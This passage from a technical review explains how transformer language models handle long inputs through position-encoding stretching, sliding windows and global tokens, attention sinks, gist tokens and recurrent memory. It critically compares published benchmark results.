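*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) describes position interpolation, which shrinks the positions in a long input to fit the range seen in training. For a model trained on inputs of 4,096 tokens to process 32,768, every position is divided by eight. The slowest pair then stays within the 27 degrees it covered in training, but the fastest pair turns only 7 degrees per token instead of 57, so neighboring tokens become harder to tell apart. Brief further training helps the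 model adjust. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that even with this training, models could be extended this way only about eightfold before their output got worse.

YaRN stretches only the pairs that need it. For a stretching factor $s$, it replaces each rotation speed by

$$\theta'_i = (1-\gamma_i)\frac{\theta_i}{s} + \gamma_i\theta_i$$

For the Llama models, Peng and colleagues set $\gamma_i$ to 0 for pairs that make less than one turn within the training length, to 1 for pairs that make more than 32 turns, and to a value in between for the rest. In the example above, this leaves the 21 fastest pairs unchanged, slows the 18 slowest by the full factor of eight, and slows the other 25 by a smaller factor.

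YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, or about 1.46 for an eightfold stretch ($s = 8$). This sharpens the softmax to counteract dilution and does not address unfamiliar angles. *Jet-Long* (2026) likewise distinguishes unseen positions, which rescaling addresses, from spreading attention, which sharper scores address.

Peng and colleagues used YaRN to stretch the context window of Llama 2 7B from 4,096 tokens to 65,536, with 400 steps of further training. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, fell from 3.51 at 8,192 tokens to 2.42 at 65,536, then rose above 10 at 131,072. With a larger stretching factor and 200 more steps on texts of the same length, perplexity at 131,072 tokens was 2.37. The model lost about two points on the MMLU exam questions.

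Low perplexity is weak evidence that a model uses distant text, because nearby text is enough to predict most words. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) applied YaRN without further training and compared it with cropping the input to the training length. The results were nearly the same, with perplexity staying level and neither model able to retrieve needles far from the question. Gelberg and colleagues explain that heads which match content rely mostly on slow pairs, which methods like YaRN have to change. These methods therefore need further training on long texts.

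Even well-trained RoPE models have a trade-off, which Wu, Du and Peng (2026) analyze in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* Pairs that rotate quickly let a head tell neighboring positions apart, but they also make scores fluctuate with distance. For a query about a country, "France" might score higher than "chair" at one distance and lower at another. Pairs that rotate slowly keep such rankings stable but barely distinguish one position from the next. With the base of 500,000 used in Llama 3, the slowest pair makes about a hundredth of a turn in 32,768 tokens. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, for a given lead in score, there is an input length beyond which at least one of these problems occurs.

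Accuracy can still improve before that limit. Rescaling the fast pairs without any training raised it by up to 25 points on Llama 3.1 8B and up to 20 on Qwen3-8B.

### Leaving position encoding out

A model without position encoding, known as NoPE, can still work out word order from the causal mask, because the first token attends only to itself, the second attends to two tokens, and so on. It has no angles that could go outside the range seen in training, but *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that such models form their own position signals. Beyond the context window, these signals also leave the range seen in training, which makes attention collapse.

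NoPE models also learn more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues show that if all tokens in an input are identical, every head in a NoPE model must spread its attention evenly. Token vectors start out almost identical, so attention is nearly even at first, and heads that attend to, say, the previous token take longer to develop. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that NoPE had been weak at complex reasoning and that Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbors, largely fixed this weakness. With these layers, using RoPE on only a quarter of the entries worked better than using it on all or none.

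Gelberg and colleagues propose a compromise called DroPE: train with RoPE, then remove it and train a little longer at the original length. They tried it on models with half a billion parameters, removing RoPE for the last 2 billion of 16 billion training tokens. These are the percentages of successful needle retrievals at twice the training length:

| Method | Needles for several keys | Needle for one key | All needles for one key |
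|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with a raised base | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

On Llama 2 7B, DroPE averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, against 21.9 for the best stretching method. The comparison somewhat favors DroPE, which had 2 billion tokens of training to adapt, while YaRN and interpolation were applied without further training.

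DroPE still failed on most of these retrievals at only twice the training length. Removing position encoding does not reduce dilution, which hurt BlockSearch even at positions common in training.

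## Sliding windows and global tokens

Dilution and unfamiliar distances both become bigger problems as a token attends to more text. A sliding window prevents both by limiting each token's attention to its neighbors, however long the input is. But distant evidence then has to pass through other tokens to reach it, and global tokens are the best-known way to reduce the number of steps.

### What a window can reach

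Beltagy and colleagues built Longformer in 2020 from RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and raised the input limit from 512 tokens to 4,096. Each token attends to a window of 512 tokens, 256 on either side. RoBERTa had learned vectors for only 512 positions, so the researchers copied that set eight times. Before any further training, the model's error at predicting hidden words was 1.96 bits per character with copied vectors and 10.30 with random ones.

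With a 4,096-token input and a 512-token window, one layer computes about 2.1 million scores, compared with 16.8 million for full attention. In the second layer, a token also receives information that its neighbors got from their own neighbors in the first. Information can therefore move up to 256 tokens per layer in either direction, or 3,072 tokens after 12 layers. The input is longer than that, so the first token receives nothing from the last thousand or so tokens.

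The figure of 3,072 is also a best case. If every token spread its attention evenly over its window, and there were no residual connections, influence would spread like a random walk, with a standard deviation of about 148 tokens after one layer and 512 after 12. About 95% of what reached a token would then come from within roughly 1,000 tokens of it. Trained heads can attend more selectively, but evidence 3,000 tokens away must still be passed on successfully at all 12 layers.

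Dilation leaves gaps in the window to extend its reach without extra computation. A head that attends to every second token reaches twice as far. In a small model that predicts text character by character, dilation on two heads lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.20 bits per character. Dilation made the model built from RoBERTa worse, probably because RoBERTa was trained without gaps. That model therefore uses windows without gaps.

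### Tokens that attend to everything

Longformer also uses a small set of global tokens, which attend to the whole input and which every token can attend to. A global token can carry information between any two positions in two layers, taking it in from position A in the first and passing it to position B in the second. Making every token of a 30-token question global adds about 246,000 attention scores per layer to the sliding window's 2.1 million.

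The choice of global tokens depends on the task. For classification, Beltagy and colleagues used the special token whose final vector the model turns into a label. For question answering, they used the question's tokens, and for WikiHop, a multiple-choice test with evidence spread over several documents, they added the candidate answers. Global attention has its own query, key and value matrices, which start as copies of the sliding-window matrices and then change in training.

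Their WikiHop experiments measured what each part contributed:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete Longformer, 4,096 tokens | 73.8% |
| Complete Longformer, 2,048 tokens | 73.1% |
| Without separate matrices for global attention | 72.2% |
| Without separate matrices or global attention | 65.5% |
| RoBERTa, reading 512-token segments | 72.4% |

Removing both global attention and its matrices lowered Longformer's score by 8.3 points. Longformer then did worse than RoBERTa, although it could process eight times as much text at once, probably because every segment given to RoBERTa included the question, while most tokens in the window-only model were far from it. These results are averages from one small 2020 model, and they don't show whether global tokens helped more on longer documents.

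### Random links and what the theorems prove

BigBird, by Zaheer and colleagues, combines sliding windows and global tokens with random links between tokens. It processes tokens in blocks because graphics processors are slow at looking up scattered single tokens. The base model divides 4,096 tokens into 64 blocks of 64. Each block attends to itself, its two neighbors, three random blocks and two global blocks, so the model computes 512 scores for an ordinary token, the same number as in a Longformer window.

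The window is much narrower than Longformer's, and after 12 layers it reaches only about 800 tokens to each side. The random links make up for this because the number of steps between two points in a random network grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. A few links per token are therefore enough to connect distant passages quickly.

An early test on 512-token inputs, without global tokens, supports the idea. On SQuAD, full attention scored 88.5, windows alone 76.4, random links alone 83.0, and windows and random links together 85.1. But random links may be unnecessary once a model has enough global tokens. A second version of BigBird, with up to 430 extra global tokens and no random links, matched or beat the version with random links on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and WikiHop, but scored 0.8 points lower on TriviaQA.

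Zaheer and colleagues also proved that sparse patterns can in principle do what full attention does. According to their first theorem, a transformer can approximate any continuous function from input sequences of fixed length to output sequences as closely as desired, even if each token attends only to itself and to one global token that attends to every token.

The proof first divides the possible inputs into a fine grid. The attention layers then give every token a code unique to that token and the whole input, and the small networks between these layers turn each code into the right output. The single global token makes these codes possible because it can collect information from the whole input.

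This guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that 12 layers are enough or that training would find it. The guarantee also depends on very precise numbers. A vector of 768 entries with 16 bits each holds about 12,000 bits, while 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain about 64,000. Real text is much more compressible, but one vector still can't preserve every detail as documents get longer.

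The second theorem is that a sparse transformer with an encoder and a decoder can simulate any computer program, again assuming unlimited precision. The simulation is slow because, to look up what it last wrote in a given place, the sparse model has to compare past steps one after another, whereas full attention compares them all at once. Simulating 1,000 steps of a simple computer therefore takes about 500,000 decoder steps.

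Their third result shows a limit of sparse attention. The task is to find, for each of $n$ unit vectors, the vector furthest from it. Full attention can do this in one layer. Each token uses the negative of its vector as the query and the vector itself as the key, so the most distant vector gets the highest score. A sparse pattern with roughly $n$ links needs roughly $n$ layers, if a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of comparing all pairs of vectors is true. Intuitively, the task requires about $n^2$ comparisons, and each sparse layer makes only about $n$.

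Most questions about a document don't require comparing every token directly with every other token. A global question token compares its query directly with every token in the text, as in full attention. The design would be weaker on a task such as checking every clause of a contract against every other clause for conflicts, because a small set of global tokens can't make all those comparisons.

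### Global tokens computed from the text

The extra tokens in BigBird's second version come from *ETC* (Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues, 2020). ETC gives the model the text and a much shorter global input, which might have one token per sentence. Text tokens attend to their neighbors and to the whole global input, and the global tokens can attend to everything. With 4,096 text tokens, 230 global tokens and a window of 84 tokens to each side, a layer computes about 2.6 million scores.

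The model has to learn to summarize each sentence in that sentence's token, so Ainslie and colleagues added a training task in which they hid whole sentences and the model predicted their summaries. They tested the model on Natural Questions, where it has to find the paragraph of a Wikipedia article that answers a real search query. Lengthening the input from 512 to 4,096 tokens raised the F1 score from 64.5 to 69.2, and adding the training task raised it to 71.7.

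*LongT5* (Guo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to design a global input. In every layer, the model adds up the vectors in each block of 16 tokens and rescales the sum. Each token then attends to all of these block summaries and to 127 neighbors on either side. An input of 4,096 tokens has 256 summaries and again requires about 2.1 million scores.

On Natural Questions, the smallest LongT5 had an F1 score of 62.4 with block summaries and inputs of 12,000 tokens. With windows alone it scored 59.7, although it could take inputs of 36,000 tokens. Guo and colleagues ran each configuration once, and some scores dip at longer inputs for no clear reason. But the summaries also improved scores at 512 tokens in both model sizes they compared.

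### Where the design breaks

When token B gets information about token A through a global token, the model never compares B's query with A's key. Instead, the global token has to select A's information with its own query in an earlier layer, before B's query is used. This works well if the global tokens are the question, because the question determines which information matters. It works less well for a classification token, which has to summarize 4,096 tokens for any token that might attend to it.

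Global tokens still have the problems that the window removes for other tokens. Their softmax covers the whole input, so their attention becomes more diluted as the input grows, and they attend across distances that may have been rare in training.

Someone also has to decide which tokens should be global. Knowledge of the input's structure can improve accuracy. On WikiHop, ETC's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.7% when Ainslie and colleagues removed structural information, including the labels that linked candidate answers to their mentions in the text. The right choice can differ between similar tasks. Restricting each summary token to its own part of the text helped slightly on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy on WikiHop by 2.7 points. In an open-ended conversation, there may be no way to tell, when the model first reads a passage, whether it will matter later.

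Adding more global tokens makes it easier to choose which ones to include but gradually reduces the benefit. If every token is global, the result is full attention, with just as many tokens competing for attention and just as much computation. LongT5 partly has this problem because its number of summaries grows with the input. At 16,384 tokens, each token attends to 1,024 summaries and only 255 ordinary tokens.

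### Attention sinks look similar but carry no distant content

Models that generate text from left to right can't use Longformer's pattern directly, because a global token at the start can't attend to later tokens. These models also need their first tokens when they use sliding windows, but for a different reason.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) reports a test in which Llama 2 13B processed a 65,000-token book while storing only the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity was 5,158, so its predictions were useless. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered perplexity to 5.40. When line breaks replaced those four tokens, perplexity was 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

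Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. When no token is relevant, a head must still assign its weight somewhere, and it tends to use the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. They call these tokens attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in a 4,096-token input. Removing a token with half of the weight doubles all the other weights, and the model was not trained with such values.

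*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never updates it with information from other tokens. The first token therefore can't carry the content of later passages. According to *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), the values of sink tokens vary much less than those of other tokens, and the sink forms regardless of what the token means.

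Xiao and colleagues tested directly whether sinks preserve distant information. They gave a version of Llama 2 7B with a 32,000-token window a stream of short lines and asked about earlier ones. The model always kept the first four tokens, and these are its percentages of correct answers:

| Distance to the answer (tokens) | 2,048 tokens stored | 4,096 stored | 8,192 stored | 16,384 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
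| 460 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.7 |
| 1,840 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 73.8 |
| 2,300 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 50.1 | 40.5 |
| 4,600 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 46.9 |
| 9,200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.7 |
| 18,400 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy drops to zero as soon as the answer leaves the stored text. A sink keeps the model's output fluent, which someone looking only at perplexity could easily mistake for memory. In the first row, the answer is equally close in all four columns, but accuracy falls by eight points as the model stores more text, as one would expect if the extra lines compete for attention.

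Researchers still disagree about whether sinks hold any information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations of a sink, as a null position for unneeded attention or as a place where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that read both images and text, cites an analysis that found structured global information in the sink. In such models, sinks can also form on parts of the image, which may come late enough in the input to have collected information.

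Newer designs are meant to make sinks unnecessary, either with a gate that lets a head output nothing, so that it has no surplus attention to dispose of, or with a learned sink that isn't part of the text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink and found that it replaced the first token as the main sink in some heads but not in others, so the design leaves it out.

### Gist tokens

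A learned summary token, such as a gist token, can work in a left-to-right model if it comes after the text it summarizes. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) describes the original form, in which the gist tokens stand between the context and the question. The gist tokens can attend to the context, but the question and answer can attend only to the gist tokens, so the model can't use any information from the context that the gist tokens fail to capture.

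Later versions place gist tokens throughout the text, so the capacity for summaries grows with the input. *UniGist* (2025) trains on whole sequences instead of separate chunks and reports that this helps retain detail. Summaries alone still lose a good deal of detail.

Mao, Li and Fox (2026), in *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens*, use gist tokens both as summaries and as an index for selecting chunks by content. Their model reads the text in chunks with a gist token after each one, and training forces later chunks to rely on those gists. When it generates an answer, it compares the current query with the gist tokens, picks the chunks whose gists score highest, and attends to the original tokens of those chunks.

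They compared several methods on the long-document tasks of LongBench with Qwen2-7B, compressing the context by a factor of eight:

| Method | Average of nine tasks | MultiFieldQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, no compression | 47.8 | 46.4 | 89.1 |
| Window with attention sinks | 38.8 | 25.3 | 89.0 |
| Activation Beacon (gists only) | 42.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| UniGist (gists only) | 43.4 | 36.5 | 89.9 |
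| Gists used to select chunks | 46.2 | 42.2 | 90.6 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the sliding window, the only method that got no further training. Scores on TriviaQA differ little between methods, perhaps because the model can answer many of the questions without the documents. On MultiFieldQA, where the questions are about details in single documents, the two methods that used only gists scored 10 to 15 points below full attention, and selecting chunks recovered more than half of that loss.

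Mao and colleagues also tried keeping the gists of all the unselected chunks in the context. For the same number of tokens, dropping those gists and including more original text worked better. So in this experiment, gist tokens were more useful for finding evidence than for replacing it.

Chunk selection beat full attention, 33.7 to 27.1, when Llama 3.2 1B answered questions over several retrieved documents. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the removal of distracting documents. But after both models had trained on question answering, full attention led 57.8 to 53.4. Much of the earlier advantage therefore came from comparing chunk selection with a model that hadn't yet learned to ignore irrelevant documents.

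## Segment recurrence and memory tokens

Longformer and similar models process the whole input at once, so they still have a maximum input length. Segment recurrence removes this limit by processing the text one segment at a time and passing stored internal states from each segment to the next. Each token attends to about the same number of others however long the text is. The model's recall of earlier segments then depends on what those states contain.

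### Transformer-XL

Earlier transformer language models split their training text into short segments and processed each one separately. They could not use text from earlier segments, and the first tokens of each segment had almost no context.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, kept the segments but let each one attend to the one before. The model processes the first segment as usual and stores the vectors that every layer produces. In the second segment, each layer computes its keys and values from the stored vectors as well as the current ones, while the queries come only from the current segment:

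$$\tilde h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1} = \left[\mathrm{SG}(h^{\,n-1}_{\tau}) \circ h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}\right]$$

$$q = h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1} W_q^\top, \qquad k = \tilde h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1} W_k^\top, \qquad v = \tilde h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1} W_v^\top$$

Here $h^{\,n}_{\tau}$ holds the vectors from layer $n$ for segment $\tau$, and $\circ$ joins two sequences end to end. SG stands for stop-gradient. Training normally traces each prediction error back through all the computation that led to it, but SG stops this at the segment boundary. This reduces the compute and memory needed for training, but because errors in one segment are never used to adjust what an earlier segment stored, the model learns to use old states without learning to write states that will be useful later.

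Reusing states also requires a different position encoding. If the model added the original position vectors, the fifth token of the stored segment and the fifth token of the current one would get the same vector, and attention couldn't tell which came first. Transformer-XL therefore uses only the distance between two tokens:

$$A_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j + q_i^\top W R_{i-j} + u^\top k_j + w^\top W R_{i-j}$$

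$R_{i-j}$ is a fixed vector for the distance, and the model learns $W$, $u$ and $w$. The first term compares content, and the second lets the preferred distance depend on the query. The last two favor certain content and certain distances regardless of the query. With this scheme, the model can attend to more stored states during inference than in training. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Dai and colleagues trained with an attention length of 384 tokens and tested with 1,600.

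When the model stores one segment, each layer can use information from one segment further back than the layer below it. With 12 layers and 512-token segments, a prediction can draw on at most 12 earlier segments, or 6,144 tokens, though as with a sliding window, it may use fewer in practice. Older tokens cannot affect the prediction, however long the text is.

Dai and colleagues also measured how much earlier text their model really used. They lengthened the context until the improvement in prediction, relative to the best model with a short context, fell below a threshold. These are the resulting lengths in words, for two groups of models of similar size:

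| Model | Hardest 10% of predictions | Hardest 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 151 million parameters | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| QRNN (a recurrent network) | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Transformer-XL, 128 million parameters | 700 | 600 | 500 |
| The same with an older relative encoding | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| The same without recurrence | 300 | 300 | 300 |
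| Plain transformer | 128 | 128 | 128 |

The paper claims that Transformer-XL uses context 80% longer than recurrent networks and 450% longer than transformers. The first figure comes from one group of models (900 tokens against 500) and the second from another (700 against 128). The plain transformer's segments seem to have been only about 128 tokens long, so it could not have used more context.

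Segment recurrence can improve predictions for reasons other than longer memory. On a dataset of shuffled sentences, where distant text is no help, removing recurrence from Transformer-XL worsened perplexity from 25.2 to 27.1. The gain must come from giving the first tokens of each segment some context. XLNet, a later model for language understanding, adopted Transformer-XL's memory.

### Smaller memories that last longer

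Transformer-XL discards its oldest states. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) proposes compressing them into fewer vectors instead. In the paper's example, each layer keeps six recent states and six compressed ones, and each compressed state replaces three old states. The 12 stored vectors therefore cover 24 tokens instead of 12. When the compressed memory is full, the model discards its oldest entries, so the memory covers a longer span of text but is still limited.

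*Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) (RMT) stores no states of ordinary tokens at all. It adds a few memory tokens to each segment, once at the start and once at the end:

$$[\,\cdot\,,\; \cdot\,,\; M_s] = \text{Transformer}\left([M_{s-1},\; H_s,\; M_{s-1}]\right)$$

$H_s$ is the text of segment $s$. Its tokens can attend to the memory tokens at the start, and the memory tokens at the end can collect information from the segment. The outputs of the memory tokens at the end replace the old memory and are passed to the next segment, so the model retains earlier information only if it copies it forward at every segment.

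This only works if the model learns during training what to copy, so RMT lets gradients flow between segments. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey, reports that the original experiments backpropagated through zero to four segments. Later experiments backpropagated through 32.

RMT's memory is tiny. A version built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had 16 memory tokens of 768 numbers each, or 12,288 numbers in total. Full attention in the same model stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each in all 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers for a single token.

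Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer* (ARMT), gave each layer a larger memory in the form of a matrix $A$. After each segment, the layer turns every memory token into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It looks up the value $\bar v_i$ that the matrix currently returns for that key, and writes only the difference:

$$\bar v_i = \frac{A_{s-1}\,\phi(k_i)}{z_{s-1}^\top \phi(k_i)}, \qquad A_s = A_{s-1} + \sum_i \beta_i\,(v_i - \bar v_i) \otimes \phi(k_i)$$

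The function $\phi$ transforms the keys, $\beta_i$ is a learned importance weight, $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors into a matrix, and $z$ keeps the results on a steady scale. If the matrix holds "kitchen" under a key for Mary's location and Mary moves to the hallway, the update replaces "kitchen" with "hallway". Entries under unrelated keys stay roughly the same. This is a big advantage over RMT, which has to copy every entry forward each time.

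With the settings used on GPT-2, the matrices hold about 3.5 million numbers in total, 288 times as many as RMT's memory. Full attention would store that many numbers for only 192 tokens.

The scale factor $z$ also needs a correction. An earlier version of this update rule erased old values from the matrix but left their keys in $z$, and failed after hundreds of updates. With the correction, a small ARMT trained on 50 key-value pairs still returned the latest value for a key after 500 updates.

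### BABILong: a few facts in millions of tokens

Most of the evidence for these models comes from BABILong, the test that hides simple facts in the text of novels. Answering "Where is Mary?" requires one fact, her last move, but "Where is the milk?" may require two, who picked it up and where that person went. In *BABILong*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent models built on GPT-2 separately for each task. They lengthened the training inputs from one or two segments to 32 segments of 512 tokens, or about 16,000 tokens.

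Rodkin and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers. GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt, while RMT and ARMT were fine-tuned on the task:

| Facts needed | Model | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | GPT-4 | 30.0 | 24.0 | – | – |
| One | RMT | 99.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| One | ARMT | 100 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 89.4 |
| Two | GPT-4 | 4.0 | 8.0 | – | – |
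| Two | RMT | 72.7 | 56.3 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| Two | ARMT | 100 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Three | GPT-4 | 12.0 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Three | RMT | 51.9 | 42.9 | 24.8 | 21.0 |
| Three | ARMT | 90.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 37.0 |

An input of 10 million tokens has about 19,500 segments, so in most of the one-fact problems RMT kept the fact through thousands of rewrites of its memory.

The comparison with GPT-4 is much less informative. The facts mention six places, so guessing would score about 17%, and GPT-4 scored below that on the two-fact and three-fact tasks. It must often have named no place, or named one in a form that the exact-match scoring rejected. Full attention also looks much steadier after task training. Kuratov and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, once trained on 1,000 one-fact examples, each scored about the same at every length up to their respective limits of 16,000 and 32,000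 tokens. Both still scored lower than the recurrent models, but each recurrent model had trained on 10,000 examples.

BABILong also suits a small memory. A one-fact problem contains between two and ten facts whether the input has 4,000 tokens or 10 million, so the amount to remember doesn't grow with the length. The facts use few names and objects, and Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuned models can quickly learn which words set them apart from the novel. A fine-tuned model also knows what kind of question is coming. The test therefore measures how well a memory protects a few items from a flood of filler, and says little about how much the memory can hold. (RMT's scores on three facts, where a problem can contain up to 320 facts, hint that its capacity is small.)

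ARMT's best-known result, 79.9% accuracy on a single-fact task at 50 million tokens, comes from the best of three trained models. The three averaged 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 40.4 points, so at least one did very badly.

ARMT's design doesn't guarantee steady accuracy at extreme lengths. In *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts*, Sivtsov, Rodkin and colleagues (2025) added ARMT's memory to the much larger Llama 3.2 1B and trained it on BABILong inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. It answered every one-fact question correctly up to 32,000 tokens but only 70% at 64,000. On two-fact questions, its accuracy fell from 94% at 32,000 tokens to 47% at 64,000. The researchers were trying to make the model faster, so they may not have tried hard to improve these scores. But the training covered only eight segments of 1,024 tokens, compared with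 32 for the GPT-2 version, and the number of times a model passes memory between segments in training may matter more than model size.

ARMT's extra capacity brought no clear benefit on ordinary text, where it predicted Wikipedia articles about as well as RMT. Rodkin and colleagues observed that it tended to keep only the last segment in memory, which they attribute to the training process rather than the architecture. That seems plausible, since ordinary training does little to reward a model for keeping information from earlier segments.

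### Infini-attention and an unsuccessful reproduction

*Leave No Context Behind* (2024), by researchers at Google, describes a matrix memory that takes in every token. Each head computes ordinary attention within the current segment. It also keeps a matrix $M$, to which it adds the keys and values of each finished segment:

$$M_s = M_{s-1} + \sigma(K)^\top V, \qquad z_s = z_{s-1} + \sum_t \sigma(K_t)$$

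To read the memory, the head uses the same queries as for the current segment and mixes the two results:

$$O = g\,\frac{\sigma(Q)\,M_{s-1}}{\sigma(Q)\,z_{s-1}} + (1-g)\,O_{\text{local}}$$

The function $\sigma$ makes all entries positive, and $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. The reading step is a form of linear attention. The basic version never deletes anything, but all the associations share one matrix and interfere with each other more as they accumulate. A variant subtracts the old value before adding the new one, as ARMT does. With keys and values of 128 entries, the matrix has 16,384 numbers, as many as ordinary attention stores for 64 tokens in one head.

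Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) describes the company's attempt to use this method to extend Llama 3 8B's context from 8,000 tokens to a million. A small 200-million-parameter model, tested first, produced text on the same topic as an earlier segment, so some information was getting through. Llama 3 8B, however, couldn't recall a number planted in an earlier segment.

The team found that about 95% of the gates $g$ had stayed near 0.5. They calculated that, at the learning rate they had used, training could move a gate only between 0.4992 and 0.5008, so the heads could hardly learn when to use the memory. After they raised the learning rate for the gates, the model continued earlier text accurately, and it produced nonsense when they removed the memory. But in a test with two segments, it recalled the number 100% of the time from the second segment and never from the first.

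Hugging Face then removed weight decay, a training penalty that was pulling the gates back towards 0.5, and trained over 16 short segments instead of two or four. The gates spread out between 0 and 1, and the model passed at least one needle test across segments. Hugging Face still judged the method too unreliable, reporting that performance got worse the more often the memory was compressed. It recommended methods such as YaRN for extending existing models to longer inputs.

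These results are decent evidence that Infini-attention is hard to add to an existing model, but weaker evidence that it can't work. Tsendsuren Munkhdalai, one of its inventors, gave the team additional details of the original experiments. The team still spent most of its time on convergence problems, found a further bug that scrambled the attention output, and ran only a few tests on the last version. Repeated compression can't explain the most striking failure, which occurred with two segments, when the model had compressed the text only once.

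### Storing facts before the question arrives

A model with a fixed-size memory does no more work on later segments than on earlier ones. In measurements by Sivtsov and colleagues, doubling the input from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens multiplied the running time of Llama 3.2 1B by 3.3 with full attention and by about 2 with ARMT. At 4,096 tokens, ARMT was about five times slower than full attention because it has to process segments in order. Like a sliding window, segment recurrence also avoids unfamiliar distances between tokens and the growing dilution of attention.

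*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) compares a recurrent model called CST with a transformer of similar size, both trained on 4,096-token inputs. The transformer's predictions got worse beyond 8,000 tokens, even with its position encoding stretched by YaRN, while CST's kept improving. At 128,000 tokens, perplexity was about 34 for CST and 83 for the transformer. The paper presents this as an illustration of failed extrapolation rather than a general comparison of the two architectures. Low perplexity also doesn't show that a model can recall a particular fact.

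A recurrent model must select what to store before it receives the question. Suppose a user gives it a 300-page contract and then asks for the notice period in clause 41. With full attention, the question's tokens can attend to every clause. A recurrent model can answer only if it stored that notice period while processing the contract, and it would also have to store every other detail the user might ask about. Putting the question before the contract would help the model select relevant details, but this isn't possible for a second question that the user asks later.

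A larger memory delays this problem but doesn't solve it. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) points out that a fixed-size state can't in general preserve information that grows with the input, and that models with such a state can't copy arbitrarily long texts. This limit applies to Transformer-XL and its successors as much as to older recurrent networks.

Tests in which the amount to remember stays fixed as inputs grow can't reveal this weakness. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) trains recurrent models on sequences of length 256 and tests whether they can reproduce ten symbols from sequences of up to 262,144. The comparison transformer gets no sequence exactly right in the median run at length 512, but it has access to only the last 277 tokens, so most of the symbols may be outside that range. The comparison therefore shows the value of having some memory over none, and ten symbols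 are few enough for almost any memory to hold.

One compromise is to let only part of the model attend to distant text. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a model that carries forward the previous segment's keys and values and lets some heads in selected layers attend to text further back. The model processes segments the same way in training and in use.

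Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, describes a system that waits until a question arrives to decide which older text to retrieve. The system keeps the last 8,192 tokens in the attention window and moves all older keys and values, unchanged, to the computer's main memory. Before the model processes a question, the system looks up the question's rare words in an index and retrieves the stored sentences that contain them. On the RULER tests at 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.8 with this method, 69.9 with full attention and 14.8 with only the recent tokens. At 32,000 tokens, Mistral 7B scored 67.8 with this method and 75.5 with full attention.

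The storage in this system grows with the text, so it loses the fixed-size memory that keeps recurrence's computing needs low. It also finds only text that matches the question's words. If the text states that Mary took the milk and later that she went to the hallway, a search for "milk" finds the first sentence but not the second. Oskin partly solves this by searching again whenever the model generates a rare word in its answer. On questions that need two such steps, Llama answered 92 out of 100 correctly at 128,000 tokens, the same as with full attention, but Mistral answered only 66 correctly at 32,000 tokens, compared with 91 with full attention. A recurrent model needs no second search if it keeps track of the milk's location as it reads.

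## Low-rank and kernel attention

Segment recurrence compresses old text after the model has processed it. Low-rank and kernel attention compress the keys within the attention calculation, so the model compares each query with a summary instead of with every key. The information a model can still find in a long input depends on which keys the summary merges.

### Linformer squeezes positions into slots

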